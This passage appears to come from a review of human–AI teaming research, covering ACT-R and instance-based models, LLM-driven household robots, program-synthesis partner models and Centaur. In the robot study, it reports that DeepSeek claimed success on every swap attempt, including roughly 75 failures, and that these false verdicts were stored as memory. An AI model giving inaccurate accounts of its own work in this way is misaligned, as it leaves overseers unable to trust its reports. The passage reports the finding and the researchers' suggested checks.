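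Gonzalez, who helped to develop IBL, reports better figures in *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans* (Bittel, 2026). Her models start at little better than chance, but after a few dozen decisions they match up to 95% of a person's choices in some controlled tasks. A good match is only a means to better team performance. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines complementarity as the team outperforming people alone or AI alone.

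*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*, a reply to an argument by Gonzalez and Heidari, objects to building AI that thinks as people do. It argues that if people are noisy and biased, their AI partners should compensate for these faults rather than share them. This objection has less force against the storytelling robot, which simulates forgetting so that it can offer a reminder but never loses its own place. The reply also objects that networks trained on human behaviour already capture much of what a cognitive model would provide. This second objection does apply to the robot, because a network might predict the storyteller's lapses equally well.

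### An LLM inside an architecture

An LLM can join an architecture as a component or replace its core. As a component, it could turn a navigator's message into a chunk and leave the decision to ACT-R's productions. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* (Gonzalez and Malloy, 2026) proposes something similar called instruction encoding, in which a large learned model translates people's goals into a form that a cognitive model can use. ACT-R's memory and timing would still govern what a synthetic pilot did with the message. The weak point would be the translation, because ACT-R would store a misread altitude in the same way as a correct one. The experiments in which LLMs wrote Soar rules differed because the LLM finished its work before the final agent started.

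In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) tested the second arrangement on a simulated household robot. They put an LLM at the centre of what they call a cognitive architecture. Software describes the robot's surroundings to the LLM in words. The LLM plans, writes notes on a scratchpad and calls tools such as "move to" and "grab", and each tool reports whether it worked. After each task, the LLM writes a report that includes its own judgement of whether it succeeded. The report goes into a database that the LLM can search before later tasks.

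The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. The second was to swap the mug and the cube, which requires a temporary place for one of them.

| Model | Shelf task | Swap task | Attempts at the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 76% | 306 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% | 66% | 320 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 44% | 81 |

These models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. DeepSeek and Qwen also ran in compressed versions that may have been weaker. Claude succeeded in all 16 of its attempts, but with so few attempts its true failure rate could still be as high as about 17%. The objects also started in the same places every time, so hundreds of attempts tested only one arrangement of the room.

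False reports were a more serious problem than the failures. DeepSeek reported success every time, even for the roughly 75 swaps that failed. The database keeps the LLM's verdict, so a failed attempt could enter memory as an example to follow. Shaji and colleagues suspect this is why memory did not consistently affect success, although it reduced the number of tool calls. They suggest having a person or a separate model check each verdict before the database stores it.

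The robot has the same main parts as an ACT-R agent, but few of ACT-R's properties survive.

| Property of ACT-R | Robot with an LLM at its core |
|---|---|
| Separate stores for the present and the past | Kept: prompt and scratchpad for the present, database for the past |
| Recent and frequently used memories are easier to recall | Lost: the search ranks reports by how similar their descriptions are |
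| Only one memory at a time reaches the productions | Lost: the prompt can hold many facts at once |
| Actions take about as long as a person's | Lost: the delay depends on the computer, and Claude took 30 to 150 seconds per request |
| Learned utilities decide between actions | Lost: the LLM picks the next tool |
| A record of why each action happened | Partly kept: a log of tool calls and notes, but not of the computation behind them |

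A designer could restore some of this by, for example, adding ACT-R's base-level activation to the search score, which would make old reports harder to find. But the LLM would still have everything in its prompt and everything it learned in training, so it would not necessarily forget as people do. Names such as "working memory" describe how a designer has organised the software. Using them does not make the evidence psychologists have collected for ACT-R's equations apply to that software.

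### Partner models written as programs

An LLM can also write a short program that describes how a partner behaves. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, call their version ROTE. It watches someone move around a grid, and an LLM writes many small Python programs that might have produced the same moves. The software then weighs the programs by how well they fit:

weight of a program ∝ prior × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

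The prior is a program's weight before any observations. Each p is the probability that the program gave to one of the n observed actions. A program gives probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides ε equally among the others. To predict the next move, ROTE runs the best programs and combines their predictions according to their weights.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1, so the action a program predicts has probability 0.9 and each of the others has probability 0.02. One program for a kitchen partner is "keep fetching onions", and another is "fetch onions until the pot is full, then fetch a plate". They predict the same moves until the pot is full. If the partner then goes for a plate, the second program, starting from equal priors, becomes 45 times as likely as the first and has about 98% of the weight. A single absent-minded move would shift the weights just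 as much in the wrong direction, until later moves corrected them.

To test ROTE on human behaviour, Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten routines, such as patrolling the grid. Another 25 people watched the first 20 moves of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the next move about as well as these people, and significantly better than behaviour cloning, an LLM that predicted moves directly, and a method that infers goals and beliefs. People were still better at predicting a clockwise patrol or someone moving all the pink blocks to a corner. With simulated characters, ROTE's programs also worked in a new layout without further observation, and better than the other methods. Once the LLM has written a program, running it takes little computation, even for long predictions.

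The human test favoured programs because participants were following routines a programmer had written. A navigator under pressure doesn't have a script. ROTE treats every departure from its program as equally random, whereas the storytelling robot's model predicts that a lapse is more likely after a long interruption. Nobody used ROTE's predictions to help a partner, so the study doesn't show that they would improve teamwork.

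*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to explain people's mistakes. The data come from puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, an LLM receives a program for the correct rule and proposes changes to a few lines. The software runs each edited program and keeps only those that reproduce the wrong answer exactly. In one case, the correct rule selects the least common object, but a program that selects the rightmost object reproduces the mistake. The rightmost-object rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so the person may have stopped checking too early.

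The programs reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong answers. On the half of the puzzles where LeGris and colleagues could compare the two methods, the LLM's edits reproduced 52.5% of wrong answers, while trying more than 16 million single-line edits reproduced 25.8%. The programs that reproduced mistakes were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% shorter when the LLM edited programs to reproduce correct answers. This suggests that people often settle for a simpler rule.

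A synthetic pilot could use this method to diagnose a misunderstanding, such as a navigator who applies one area's altitude limit everywhere. But the method explains an answer the person has already given and does not predict the next one. It also often produces more than one explanation, with a median of two programs for each mistake. LeGris and colleagues stress that their programs represent the rule a person ended up with, not how the person arrived at it.

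These methods differ in how much a designer must supply before they can produce explicit structure. ROTE comes close to avoiding hand-coding, since it needs only a description of the scene and a list of possible actions. LeGris and colleagues relied on a special programming language for these puzzles and 400 correct solutions that people had written in it, although an LLM wrote over 90% of the solutions for another 400 puzzles. More structure can also make predictions worse. When Jha and colleagues forced ROTE to describe human play as a strict list of states and transitions, its predictions were less accurate than with a looser format.

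Readable code also isn't a theory of how the mind works. ACT-R applies the same limits on memory and attention to every task, whereas an LLM can write a program that remembers every move perfectly. Such a program might predict a partner's routine well but fail to predict when the partner will forget it.

### Do architectures predict people better?

If cognitive architectures are the better models of people, they should predict people's behavior more accurately. Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez tested this in the maze experiments with 400 people, who each played 40 games in one maze. The table shows how often each model predicted which of four targets a person would collect.

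| What the person could see | Best target compared with the nearest poorer one | IBL | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | A little farther | 69% | 66% | 65% |
| Whole grid | Much farther | 56% | 59% | 52% |
| One square at a time | A little farther | 61% | 66% | 65% |
| One square at a time | Much farther | 38% | 60% | 54% |

Overall, IBL led in only one condition, and it fell far behind in the hardest one. But it was ahead in the first ten games, when there was little behaviour to learn from, as there is when a synthetic teammate has just met its partner. The IBL model also ran with default settings, which lowered the performance of Seow and colleagues' agent by about 15 percentage points. The language models weren't tuned to human data either, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach would do better if both were at their best.

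A language model can play a game well without playing it as people do. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compares people and LLMs on a card task in which players learn by experience which decks pay best. The LLMs scored higher, and when the researchers fitted a model of learning to both groups, they found that the LLMs learned faster, reacted more strongly to outcomes and chose more consistently. An RL pilot that practised with such an LLM as its navigator would learn to work with a partner that adapts faster than a person does.

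Training on human choices can reduce this difference, and Centaur is the largest attempt to do so. Binz and colleagues created it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical commentary, reports that Centaur predicted behaviour better than every specialised cognitive model in the comparison. Its developers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, Newell's goal for architectures, but weakened the claim when they published the work in 2025.

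*Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, though it doesn't dispute the predictions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether a model that reproduces people's choices therefore shares their mental processes. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) provides evidence from other LLMs that agreement with people's choices alone doesn't establish that the same mechanism produced both.

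A synthetic pilot mainly needs good predictions, and this objection bears on them when the pilot does something that no recording covers, such as sending reminders for the first time. Suppose a navigator used an instruction once, a minute ago. With a decay of 0.5, a threshold of −2 and a noise setting of 0.4, ACT-R gives a 47% chance that the navigator still remembers it. A reminder halfway through that minute counts as another use and raises the chance to 89%. ACT-R can make this prediction without data on reminders because it includes a theory of how repetition affects memory. A model like Centaur would have to generalise from what it learned about repetition from its 160 tasks, though it might still be more accurate.
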